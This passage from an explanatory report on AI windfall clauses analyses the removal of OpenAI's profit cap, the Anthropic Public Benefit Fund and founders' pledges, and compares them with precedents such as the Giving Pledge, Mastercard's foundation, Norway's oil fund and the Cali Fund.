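The warrant narrows this gap by an unknown amount. At a company value of $5 trillion, the Foundation would need another 54% of the company, on top of its 26%, to match the cap. At $10 trillion, it would need another 64%. The warrant would only just be starting to pay out at $5 trillion, which is roughly what the company would be worth after a tenfold rise in its share price.

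The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that capped claims total $1 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual total. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion, which lowers the break-even value to $368 billion. On that estimate, the nonprofit would have been entitled to $228 billion of a company worth $500 billion, so it lost money on the exchange immediately. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since.

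The reported 20% annual increase, however, would make the cap less valuable to the nonprofit. If it applied to all $1 trillion of claims, they would grow to $15.4 trillion in 15 years. The cap would then have protected very little, because the company would have to be worth nearly $21 trillion before the cap gave the nonprofit more than a 26% stake would.

Even if the total were public, a fair price for giving up the cap would depend on how uncertain OpenAI's future was. A company might be worth $500 billion because everyone is sure of that value, or because it has a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and is otherwise worthless. If the capped claims total $1 trillion, the nonprofit's right to the excess is worth nothing in the first case and $400 billion on average in the second. A 26% stake is worth $130 billion in both. A board that believed OpenAI's talk of creating vastly more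 value than any existing company should have asked a high price.

### Did OpenAI need to remove it?

OpenAI mainly argued that it could not raise enough money otherwise. It said in 2024 that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity". Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined because of the structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change.

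*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that Bloomberg described the October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to take. Both accounts could be true, since some investors can refuse while others compete for a place. But a company with more offers than it can accept is not obviously short of money. The conditions attached to the investments are better evidence for OpenAI's argument, because the company would have had to deal with those investors if it kept the cap.

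Altman gave a different reason in his May 2025 letter to employees. He wrote that the cap made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make an extreme windfall less likely, so the cap matters less, but that doesn't justify removing it. If a windfall is unlikely, a cap costs investors little, and keeping it would have protected against being wrong about competition.

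Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but objects that this doesn't explain why OpenAI also lifted the caps for existing investors. They had accepted their caps when they invested, and OpenAI did not need to offer more to get money it had already spent.

In principle, a fair exchange could have dealt with this. A capped claim is worth less than an uncapped one, so the early investors should have received fewer shares and the nonprofit more. The dispute is about whether 26% and a warrant were enough. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised its board, but the public cannot check whether the exchange was fair without knowing the caps or the size of the warrant. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI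 restructure* reported.

He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a loss above $500 billion was plausible. The higher figure is impossible at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used, which included the nonprofit's own interest. Even if the nonprofit had been entitled to the entire company, exchanging that for $130 billion in shares would have cost it $370 billion.

Not For Private Gain was more cautious. Its members said they would be pleased if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up, and would otherwise consider the deal a loss for the public. They also thought the deal was much better than the December 2024 plan, which would reportedly have given the nonprofit about $30 billion in shares. The available evidence does not support a firmer verdict on the price, but OpenAI could settle much of the argument by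 publishing the terms.

### The profit test in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained another kind of trigger. Microsoft had no right to OpenAI's AGI technologies, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern, so the two companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

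That sum is slightly below the first threshold in the 2020 windfall function, even if OpenAI earned all of it in one year. But unlike a windfall clause, the test was used to determine when Microsoft would lose access to new technology, so a high figure favoured Microsoft. OpenAI could have built a system that outperformed people at most jobs and still have had to share it with Microsoft because it was not profitable enough. A test of what a system *could* earn also requires a forecast, which is harder to check than audited profits.

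Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). Reaching AGI therefore no longer ends Microsoft's access, and the nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to govern the technology. The nonprofit can still appoint the company's directors and block unsafe releases.

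### Who could have enforced the cap?

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put in $38 million during its early years, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. He demanded up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

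The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. His claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had a three-year time limit, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

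The verdict shows that a donor who waits too long can lose the chance to enforce a company's founding promises, and waiting is easy when the company changes its structure in several steps over many years. It didn't settle whether OpenAI's promises were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them, so it doesn't rule out enforcement by a donor who sues in time. The time limits that would protect a signed windfall clause from shareholder lawsuits can also block lawsuits by people who want a promise kept.

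Musk had also asked California for *relator* status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general refused. That left the two attorneys general as the public's main representatives, and they had decided to negotiate.

The nonprofit had the most direct claim to the excess profits, but its board unanimously approved the exchange. Altman sits on that board and runs the company. After the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, has since given some evidence against that view, testifying at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested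 delays to models twice. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, as its agreements with the states require.

A windfall clause would have the same weakness if the distributor's directors also worked for the signatory or sat on its board. However carefully lawyers draft a contract, the party owed the money can usually agree to accept something else. A clause could reduce this risk by barring the signatory's directors and staff from the distributor's board. It could also require a court or an attorney general to approve any exchange, after the distributor publishes an independent estimate of what it would give up.

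## What have AI companies pledged since?

Since OpenAI dropped its profit cap, the largest promises to share the wealth from AI have come from Anthropic. On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, the company announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The company's founders and many of its employees have also promised to give away shares of their own.

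These promises are large, whereas Anthropic would owe nothing under a windfall clause today. But Anthropic and its founders appear free to withdraw most of them, and it is hard to identify anyone outside the company who could prevent that.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. Nor had Anthropic said who would run the fund. Its S-1, the filing for its share sale, became public eight days later. The filing shows that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, according to Canelakes. Stockholder approval was a condition of the commitment, so the company presumably obtained it, though Canelakes does not mention a vote.

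She also cites a report by the news site TechCrunch that the baseline is $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. If so, the board could add the first extra 2% at a share price of $124.50.

The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, valuing the fund's holding at about $74 billion. By 4 December they had reached roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), and the holding was worth about $102 billion. If the shares rose less than 4% further, to $124.50, the board would face its first decision about adding shares. An extra 2% of the company would then be worth about $45 billion.

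The 5% figure is already slightly out of date because it uses the number of shares at the end of June. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, nearly all of them new. At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the fund owned roughly 4.7% of the company. Anthropic may well issue many more shares to pay for computing power, which would shrink the fund's percentage further unless the board adds to the fund.

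### How large could the fund become?

The promise of 2% "for every 50% increase" could mean two things. Each step could be 50% above the previous one, so the price must reach $124.50, then $186.75, then about $280. Or each step could be 50% of the original baseline, so the price must rise by $41.50 each time. The table assumes that the board approves every step, the fund keeps all its shares, and new share issues do not dilute them.

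| Growth since the offering | Share price | Fund's stake if each step builds on the last | Fund's stake if every step is 50% of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $124.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | $166 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times | $249 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | $415 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | $830 | 15% | 41% |

If the company grows tenfold, it will have passed five steps if the steps compound, or 18 if each is measured from the baseline. It would then be worth about $15 trillion, and the difference between 15% and 41% of that is about $3.9 trillion.

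The compounding version is the safer guess until Anthropic publishes the milestones, as it has promised to do. Its phrase "above a set baseline" fits the more generous reading better, but on that reading the fund would be due nearly the whole company by the time the price had risen 25-fold, which Anthropic is unlikely to have intended.

The milestones will also need a definition of "value". If Anthropic sold $750 billion of new shares at $83 each, the company would be worth 50% more, but no existing shareholder would be richer. Setting the baseline as a share price avoids this problem. The board would still need to decide how long the price must stay above a milestone, since a stock that can rise by more than a third in two weeks can also fall by as much.

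All these figures are upper limits, because the additions are at the board's discretion and it could add nothing even if the share price rose tenfold. The additions would cost shareholders fairly little, at least at the start. At $124.50, giving up 2% of the company would cost them about $2.50 per share out of a gain of $41.50.

### Who controls the fund?

The fund is a limited liability company, and Anthropic owns all of it. This differs from an ordinary gift of shares, which makes a charity a part-owner of the business. Any dividend Anthropic paid on the fund's shares would go to its own subsidiary. No value passes from other shareholders to the public until the fund donates its shares or sells them and gives away the money. A parent company can normally take back what its subsidiary owns unless the subsidiary's rules prevent it, and Anthropic has not published the fund's rules.

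Under American tax law, Anthropic can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported for the Associated Press. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act.

Anthropic chose an LLC because it wanted the freedom to switch between different forms of giving. Mittendorf agreed that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. This is an advantage if the fund helps people who have lost their jobs to AI, one of the few purposes Anthropic has mentioned. However, he thought such payments would put the company in a "gray area", because it would be less clear how the public was benefiting.

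LLCs also disclose less than charitable foundations and have no minimum spending rate. A private foundation in the United States must pay out about 5% of its endowment each year, which would be roughly $5 billion for a fund of this size. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for the fund's payments. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's recent $50 million commitment to nonprofits in the San Francisco area did not come from the fund.

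The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. This rule doesn't apply to the rest of the company, which has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anthropic's board will decide whether the fund grows. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), most of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the Trust elects four of the seven. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1% of that vote. The trustees appoint their own successors.

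This is better protection than an ordinary company's board would offer, since the trustees gain nothing if the directors they elect withhold shares from the fund. But the people the fund might help have no say in choosing the trustees or the directors. The fund's shares carry no vote, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), and a vote would mean little anyway while Anthropic owned the fund.

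Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor" while keeping control and resisting disclosure. The S-1 has since addressed part of his complaint about disclosure, but not the one about control. Phil Buchanan, who welcomed the fund, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who thought success in business had made them wise about charity. He advised it to support existing, effective nonprofits.

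Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, saw an advantage in the timing because investors could "know what they're buying". Anyone who paid $83 in November could take the fund into account.

### The founders' and employees' promises

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they held about 1.69 billion shares in total before the offering. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price and about $162 billion at $120 a share. At $120 a share, a founder who kept the pledge would still have stock worth nearly $6 billion.

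None of this is legally binding. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The term "philanthropic causes" could cover almost anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government programme of investment accounts for American children. It is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80% (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

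The founders would lose little of their power by giving the shares away. A founder keeps a say over the controlling share by holding just 2% of the stock he or she had at the offering. This removes one reason to break the promise, but it also means the founders could give away a fortune and still control most shareholder votes.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company would add $53 billion. At $120 a share, the total would be about $96 billion.

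Anthropic filed the formal terms of the employees' programme with the S-1. Canelakes describes the matching rates but doesn't say whether an employee can back out before handing over the shares. Employees can't take the shares back once they are in a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity whose donor recommends how to spend the money, because the charity then owns them. But these funds don't have to spend a minimum amount each year, so the money can sit there for years.

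Very few shares can be sold or donated yet, because many employees must hold most of theirs until spring 2027 and the founders face restrictions for up to a year after the offering.

Anthropic says that these pledges and the fund together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) explains that this total includes the founders' 80% pledge. That pledge covers about 8% of the company, so about two-fifths of the total is promises that the seven founders can withdraw at any time.

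Anthropic's founders may well keep their pledges. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that two of them, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many donors in the technology industry, told Pollard that the new money was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the rise of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, about 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

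### OpenAI, SpaceX and other developers

The OpenAI Foundation said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, jobs and the economy, resilience to AI, and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil its earlier $25 billion commitment. The foundation owns its stake in OpenAI outright, and it may speed up after OpenAI lists its shares, planned for 2027, because they would then be easier to sell.

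The foundation's wealth is nevertheless more secure than the Anthropic fund's. The two attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring can sue if the foundation misuses its assets, though not simply because it spends less than it predicted.

Elon Musk promised on 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also develops the AI model Grok. Pollard and Grantham-Philips mention the promise without giving an amount or a recipient, and add that Musk has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy.

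Their article describes no similar pledge by Google, Meta, Microsoft or a Chinese developer, but it was mainly about companies preparing to list their shares, so this is weak evidence that no such pledge exists. Google did make a charitable promise before its 2004 listing, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, runs his philanthropy through an LLC, as Anthropic plans to.

Google and Amazon will also bear part of the cost of Anthropic's donations. According to Zinner, Google owns 13.4% of the company and Amazon owns 14.6%. If the fund gave away its entire $102 billion, it would cost them roughly $14 billion and $15 billion as shareholders. Neither can vote on general shareholder matters.

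### How do the pledges compare with a windfall clause?

The table values Anthropic's shares at $120. The first row describes the 2020 proposal.

| Commitment | Trigger | Size | Outside party able to sue | Power to revoke | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Annual profit above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of the profit in each bracket | The distributor | Only with the distributor's consent | Humanity broadly |
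| Anthropic's fund | None for the first 5%; a 50% rise in value for each further 2% | About $102 billion so far | None apparent | Anthropic owns the fund, and its board need not add shares | Undecided; perhaps nonprofits or particular groups of people |
| Anthropic's founders | None | 80% of their shares, about $162 billion | None | Each founder can withdraw | Undecided |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | An employee's pledge | About $96 billion | A charity, once it owns the shares | None after the shares reach a charity; unclear before | Charities, often through donor-advised funds |
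| OpenAI Foundation | None | At least $1 billion in a year; $25 billion with no date | Two attorneys general, over misuse of its assets | Can change its spending plans but not its charitable purpose | Health, jobs, AI resilience and communities |
| Elon Musk | None reported | "Some" SpaceX shares | None known | Apparently unrestricted | Not reported |

The pledges compare best with the windfall clause on size and timing. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was only $16.3 billion, so its profits are far below the first threshold of the 2020 brackets. Even at much higher profits, an actual 5% stake would be worth more than payments under the clause, which was designed for extreme outcomes. Leaving taxes aside, the clause would take more than 5% of profits only once they passed about $1.5 trillion a year, and more than 15% only above about $4.5 trillion.

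The fund could also sell shares and help people who had lost their jobs while Anthropic was still spending everything it earned on growth.

Almost nobody could make the donors pay. Anthropic owes the public no debt that a distributor could sue to collect, and its other shareholders would have little reason to complain if the fund never spent anything, because they would be richer. The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to having an outside enforcer, but the attorneys general who oversee it protect the assets it already owns and cannot compel OpenAI to give it more.

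Anthropic could fix much of this without giving up its flexibility. It could write the fund's purposes and a minimum rate of spending into a contract that gives an independent body the right to sue. It could also make the 2% additions automatic and publish the exact prices that trigger them. The founders could sign binding agreements to transfer their shares once the restrictions on donating them end.

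## Do the historical precedents support the idea?

O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2020 that a windfall clause is less unusual than it looks. Companies had already promised fixed shares of their profits to charity, governments had saved oil money for future citizens, and billionaires had pledged half their fortunes. These examples show that people make such promises, but the report only briefly covers whether they keep them.

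Eight of the examples are specific enough to check: a mining company's offer to the Belgian Congo, the American "5 percent club", the food company Newman's Own, Google's pledge before it went public, the Giving Pledge, the Founders Pledge, Norway's oil fund, and contracts between American local governments and sports teams. O'Keefe and his co-authors also cited OpenAI's profit cap, which no longer exists. Three arrangements they did not cite are also good tests. Mastercard gave shares to a foundation in 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed a framework for sharing influenza vaccine in 2011, and the Cali Fund began asking companies to pay for genetic data in 2025.

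### Gifts out of profits

During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. In 1946 the company, worried that these profits would lead to criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a cheque to pay for social welfare. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cheque's value at between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company was earning.

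O'Keefe and his co-authors present this as a precedent for a firm distributing massive, unexpected profits, but the firm had made no promise beforehand and chose the sum itself after it had the money. The episode does support their argument that a company with an embarrassing windfall may want to give some of it away to protect itself. The independent Congolese state took over the company's mines in 1967, though a single payment two decades earlier was unlikely to prevent that.

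The governor who refused was acting for the Congolese, who had not chosen him, and he had his own reasons to say no. A distributor could be in the same position if its managers were close to the company or its home government. A windfall clause should therefore oblige the distributor to collect what the company owes.

The 5 percent club was an informal group of leading American companies in the 1960s and 1970s that gave 5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. Payment depended only on making a profit, and members were free to stop. O'Keefe and his co-authors cite the club to show that many firms can make the same commitment together, but they do not say how much the members gave in total or how many stopped.

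At the time, American companies could deduct gifts of up to 5% of their taxable income, so the club asked members to give the most they could deduct. At a corporate tax rate of 48%, which applied for much of the period, each dollar given cost shareholders about 52 cents. Even so, 5% is demanding, and far more than any company would owe today under the 2020 windfall function. However, the club's members were giving away ordinary profits, and a company could give less in a bad year.

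The actor Paul Newman and a friend founded Newman's Own in 1982 to sell salad dressing, and the company has generated more than $600 million for charity. It now passes all its profits to the Newman's Own Foundation, a charity that owns the whole company, so there are no other shareholders to object.

A large AI developer would find this hard to copy. Making salad dressing takes little capital. OpenAI started as a charity, but donations could not pay for its computers, so it had to sell claims on its profits. American law also normally stops a private foundation from owning more than 20% of a business. Congress made an exception in 2018 that suits Newman's Own, but it applies only when the foundation owns all the voting shares and the business gives it all the profits. In the present-day example, the signatory that earns $2 trillion would owe $174 billion in one year, about 290 times what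 Newman's Own has produced in four decades.

### Google and Mastercard

Two well-known companies made charitable commitments when they first sold shares to the public, and the results were very different.

In 2004 Google said it would contribute significant resources to a foundation, including staff time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". O'Keefe and colleagues state that Google followed through in 2005. It started that year by giving $90 million to a new Google Foundation and announcing that it would set aside three million shares, about 1% of the company, over up to 20 years. But in 2006 it put most of its philanthropy into Google.org, a division of the company. This gave Google more freedom, since a division can invest in businesses and lobby governments, but it also left much of the promised money under Google's control.

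The wording makes it nearly impossible to say whether Google kept its promise. "Approximately" leaves the amount open, and "in some form" could cover free advertising or engineers' time. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, and 1% of that would be about $1 billion. No outside body has a right to that sum or to an account of how Google has spent it.

Mastercard belonged to a group of banks until it went public in 2006. As part of the offering, it gave 13.5 million new shares, about a tenth of the company, to the Mastercard Foundation, a separate charity in Canada. The gift was worth about $526 million at the offer price of $39 a share. By early 2024 the share price had risen about 120-fold, allowing for a stock split, and the foundation's remaining shares were worth roughly $40 billion. The foundation spends the money mainly on education and jobs for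 young people in Africa.

The gift did not depend on any trigger, and Mastercard could not take it back. For most of the time since, the foundation could sell only enough shares to pay for its charitable work, which is a large part of why it gained so much. If Mastercard had done badly, the same rule would have left the foundation with shares that were losing value and that it could not sell. The gift also helped Mastercard by putting a tenth of the shares with an owner unlikely to sell to a hostile bidder.

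This is strong evidence for giving early. The banks gave up shares worth about half a billion dollars in 2006, and giving away the same tenth of the company in 2024 would have cost shareholders more than $40 billion. It is weaker evidence for a windfall clause, because Mastercard would never have owed anything under the 2020 function. Its profit in 2023 was about $11 billion, or roughly 0.01% of gross world product, which is still far below the first threshold.

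Anthropic's public benefit fund is similar in form to Mastercard's gift, but the percentage is half as large. The Mastercard Foundation is also independent of Mastercard, whereas Anthropic owns its fund.

An independent foundation can still spend slowly, though. The Lilly Endowment, whose wealth comes from shares in the drug company Eli Lilly, has more than doubled its assets since 2022 because of demand for new weight-loss drugs. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it paid out 3.4% of its assets in 2023 and 3% in 2024. It reached 5% in 2025, for the first time since 2009. The endowment is probably the closest example of a charity with a technological windfall, and most of the new money is still invested.

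### The Giving Pledge and the Founders Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The promise is voluntary, and the organisers do not track who has kept it.

The fullest attempt to check is Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a study for the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research centre that campaigns against inequality. They assembled estimates from public announcements and news reports for the 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed. For each living signer, they calculated:

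share given = gifts to date / (current wealth + gifts to date)

Laura and John Arnold had given away $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62% of the total. They were the only living signers from the original 2010 American group to have given away more than half.

But the pledge lets people wait until they die, so a living signer who has given 20% has not broken it. Signers who have died are a fairer test, and Collins and colleagues found that 8 of the 22 Americans among them gave away at least half of their wealth. The number may be nine, because their breakdown appears to count Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune, separately from the other eight. Some estates were still unresolved, but on the figures so far, around 40% of these signers kept the promise.

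Many signers have fallen behind because their fortunes grew faster than their giving. Thirty-two of the original signers were still billionaires in 2025, and their combined wealth had risen by 283%, or 166% after inflation. A signer who had $10 billion in 2010 and has since given away $5 billion would have given half of the original fortune. But if the signer's wealth still grew as fast as the group's, it would now be about $38 billion, and the share given would be only 12%. A windfall clause avoids this problem by charging a percentage of each year's profit.

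Signers have still given a substantial amount. The original group had donated about $206 billion by 2025, more than the $174 billion that a company with $2 trillion in profits would owe for a year. But 80% of it went to private foundations, which the donors often control, and another $5 billion or so probably went to donor-advised funds. The foundations of the living original signers paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023. This was well above the median for American foundations with more than $1 billion, which *Gilded Giving 2026* puts at 5.1% in 2024, barely above the legal minimum.

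Nobody knows how much of the $206 billion signers would have given without the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people give more when they commit in advance, partly because giving up money they already have bothers them more than giving up money they have yet to receive. They accept that the results may not apply to companies, though they might apply to the people who run them. The Giving Pledge is a poor test of this theory, because most signers were already billionaires when they signed. George Soros never signed, but Lake (2026) estimated that he had given away 76% of his fortune, a larger share than the Arnolds.

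Signers can also leave. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019 and withdrew in 2024, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle "amended" his commitment, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging others to follow, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). Anthropic's founders could withdraw their pledges just as easily.

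The Founders Pledge, which began in London in 2015, has a much stricter design. It asks entrepreneurs to sign a legally binding promise to give away a percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their shares. A founder who owns a fifth of a start-up and pledges 5% owes nothing if the company fails. If it sells for $100 million, she receives $20 million and owes $1 million.

This is the closest private example to a windfall clause. The founder signs an enforceable contract while her shares may be worth nothing. A specific event, the sale of her company, then triggers a payment in proportion to her gain and provides the cash for it. By about 2024, members had pledged roughly $10 billion and paid around a tenth of it. Most had not yet sold their companies, so the unpaid amount doesn't show how many pledges were broken.

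The Founders Pledge differs from a windfall clause in who pays and how much. A founder gives away her own money, so she has no shareholders to answer to. If she has promised $1 million out of $20 million and helps choose the charity, she has little reason to hire lawyers to escape the pledge. The Founders Pledge is encouraging evidence that people will sign binding promises about uncertain fortunes, but we can't infer from it how a company would behave if it owed $174 billion a year.

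### Norway's oil and Miami's baseball team

Norway is the most successful example of sharing a windfall. Its government collects most of the profit from the country's oil and gas and puts the money in an investment fund for present and future citizens. The fund held over $1 trillion in 2020, when O'Keefe and colleagues cited it, and about $2 trillion by the end of 2025. The government's guideline is to spend only about 3% of the fund in a typical year, roughly what the investments can earn after inflation.

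Norway gets its share of oil profits through law and ownership, so it never had to persuade companies to be generous. It claimed the seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, and required companies to get a licence to drill. The state taxes their oil profits at 78% and owns large stakes in the fields. Companies owe the tax as soon as they make a profit, whereas a windfall clause applies only above a threshold. Nobody owns AI in the way that Norway owned its seabed, and whether governments should tax AI companies or buy stakes in them is a separate question.

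The fund also serves only Norwegians. Its $2 trillion comes to about $350,000 for each of them, but would be $250 each if divided among everyone in the world.

O'Keefe and his co-authors add that such funds are already larger than anything the clause would produce, because governments held well over $8 trillion in them. But those savings built up over decades, while the clause's payment would be due every year. A signatory that owed $488 billion a year, as in their example, would pay $8 trillion in about 16 years, even before any return on investment.

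Their other public example supports the idea much less than they may have realised. When an American local government helps pay for a stadium, the team becomes more valuable, and the owner can sell it at a large profit. Some contracts therefore give the public a share of the gain. O'Keefe and his co-authors mention these clauses, and even call them windfall clauses, but do not examine how they have worked.

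The sale of the Miami Marlins baseball team is a discouraging precedent. Jeffrey Loria bought the team in 2002 for about $158 million. Local taxpayers later paid for most of a new stadium, under an agreement that gave them 5% of the profit if he sold the team within a set number of years. In 2017 he sold it for $1.2 billion. A 5% share of the difference between those prices would be about $52 million. But the agreement allowed several deductions when calculating profit, and Loria's accountants calculated a loss of about $141 million. Miami-Dade County sued and eventually settled for $4.2 million.

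The contract was binding, the trigger was a simple sale, and the gain was widely reported. The public still received about 8% of what a straightforward calculation would suggest, because the formula Loria and the county had agreed on could turn a billion-dollar gain into a loss. Hollywood's writers and producers had the same trouble with net profits.

### Flu vaccines and genetic data

Two international schemes set out how companies should share the benefits of something they receive from the rest of the world. Companies have signed up to one and almost entirely ignored the other.

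In 2007 Indonesia, which had many cases of bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO. It objected that companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, the WHO's member countries adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A manufacturer that wants samples from the WHO's network of laboratories must now sign a contract, in which vaccine makers generally promise to donate or sell cheaply around 10% of the vaccine they produce during a future influenza pandemic. The companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards preparing for a pandemic.

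This arrangement is structured much like a windfall clause. The companies commit a fixed share of their output long before an event that may never happen. Their yearly payments keep the arrangement working in the meantime, like the small sums due below the windfall threshold. Companies have paid well over $200 million so far. The main promise remains untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

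The 2009 swine flu pandemic gives some reason for doubt. Before the framework existed, rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine supply. The WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but most arrived too late to do much good. A contract with a manufacturer does not bind the government of the country where the vaccine is made, and that government may block exports until its own citizens are safe. The US government could likewise stop a distributor from sending an American company's money abroad. Profits are also harder to measure than vaccine doses, because a company can use accounting to reduce the profits it reports.

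The Cali Fund deals with a similar complaint about genetic data. Researchers put the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes into open databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. Countries agreed in 2024 that companies profiting from the data should pay into a fund for nature and for the communities that protect it. The suggested contribution is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. A drug company with $50 billion of revenue and $10 billion of profit would pay $100 million at the profit rate or $50 million at the revenue rate.

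The fund opened in February 2025, and its designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. By the end of that year it had received one contribution, $1,000 from a British company called TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). Two more companies had paid by October 2026, bringing total contributions to $7,085, and another two had pledged $3,571 between them, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). None of the three donors was a large drug company.

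Payment to the Cali Fund is voluntary. Countries invited one another to pass laws or create incentives to encourage companies to contribute, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that none had done so or was even discussing it. Juliette Landry of the French research institute IDDRI told AFP that, without strong and consistent incentives, companies will see little reason to pay while their rivals pay nothing. The fund lacks the rule that avoids this difficulty in the model by Bova and colleagues, where no developer owes anything until all its rivals have joined.

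Companies also want safeguards over how the fund spends their money, and an assurance that paying into it will protect them from having to pay again under national laws. The drug industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. Sherrington and Healy (2026) reported in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature*, from documents they obtained, that the federation had also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

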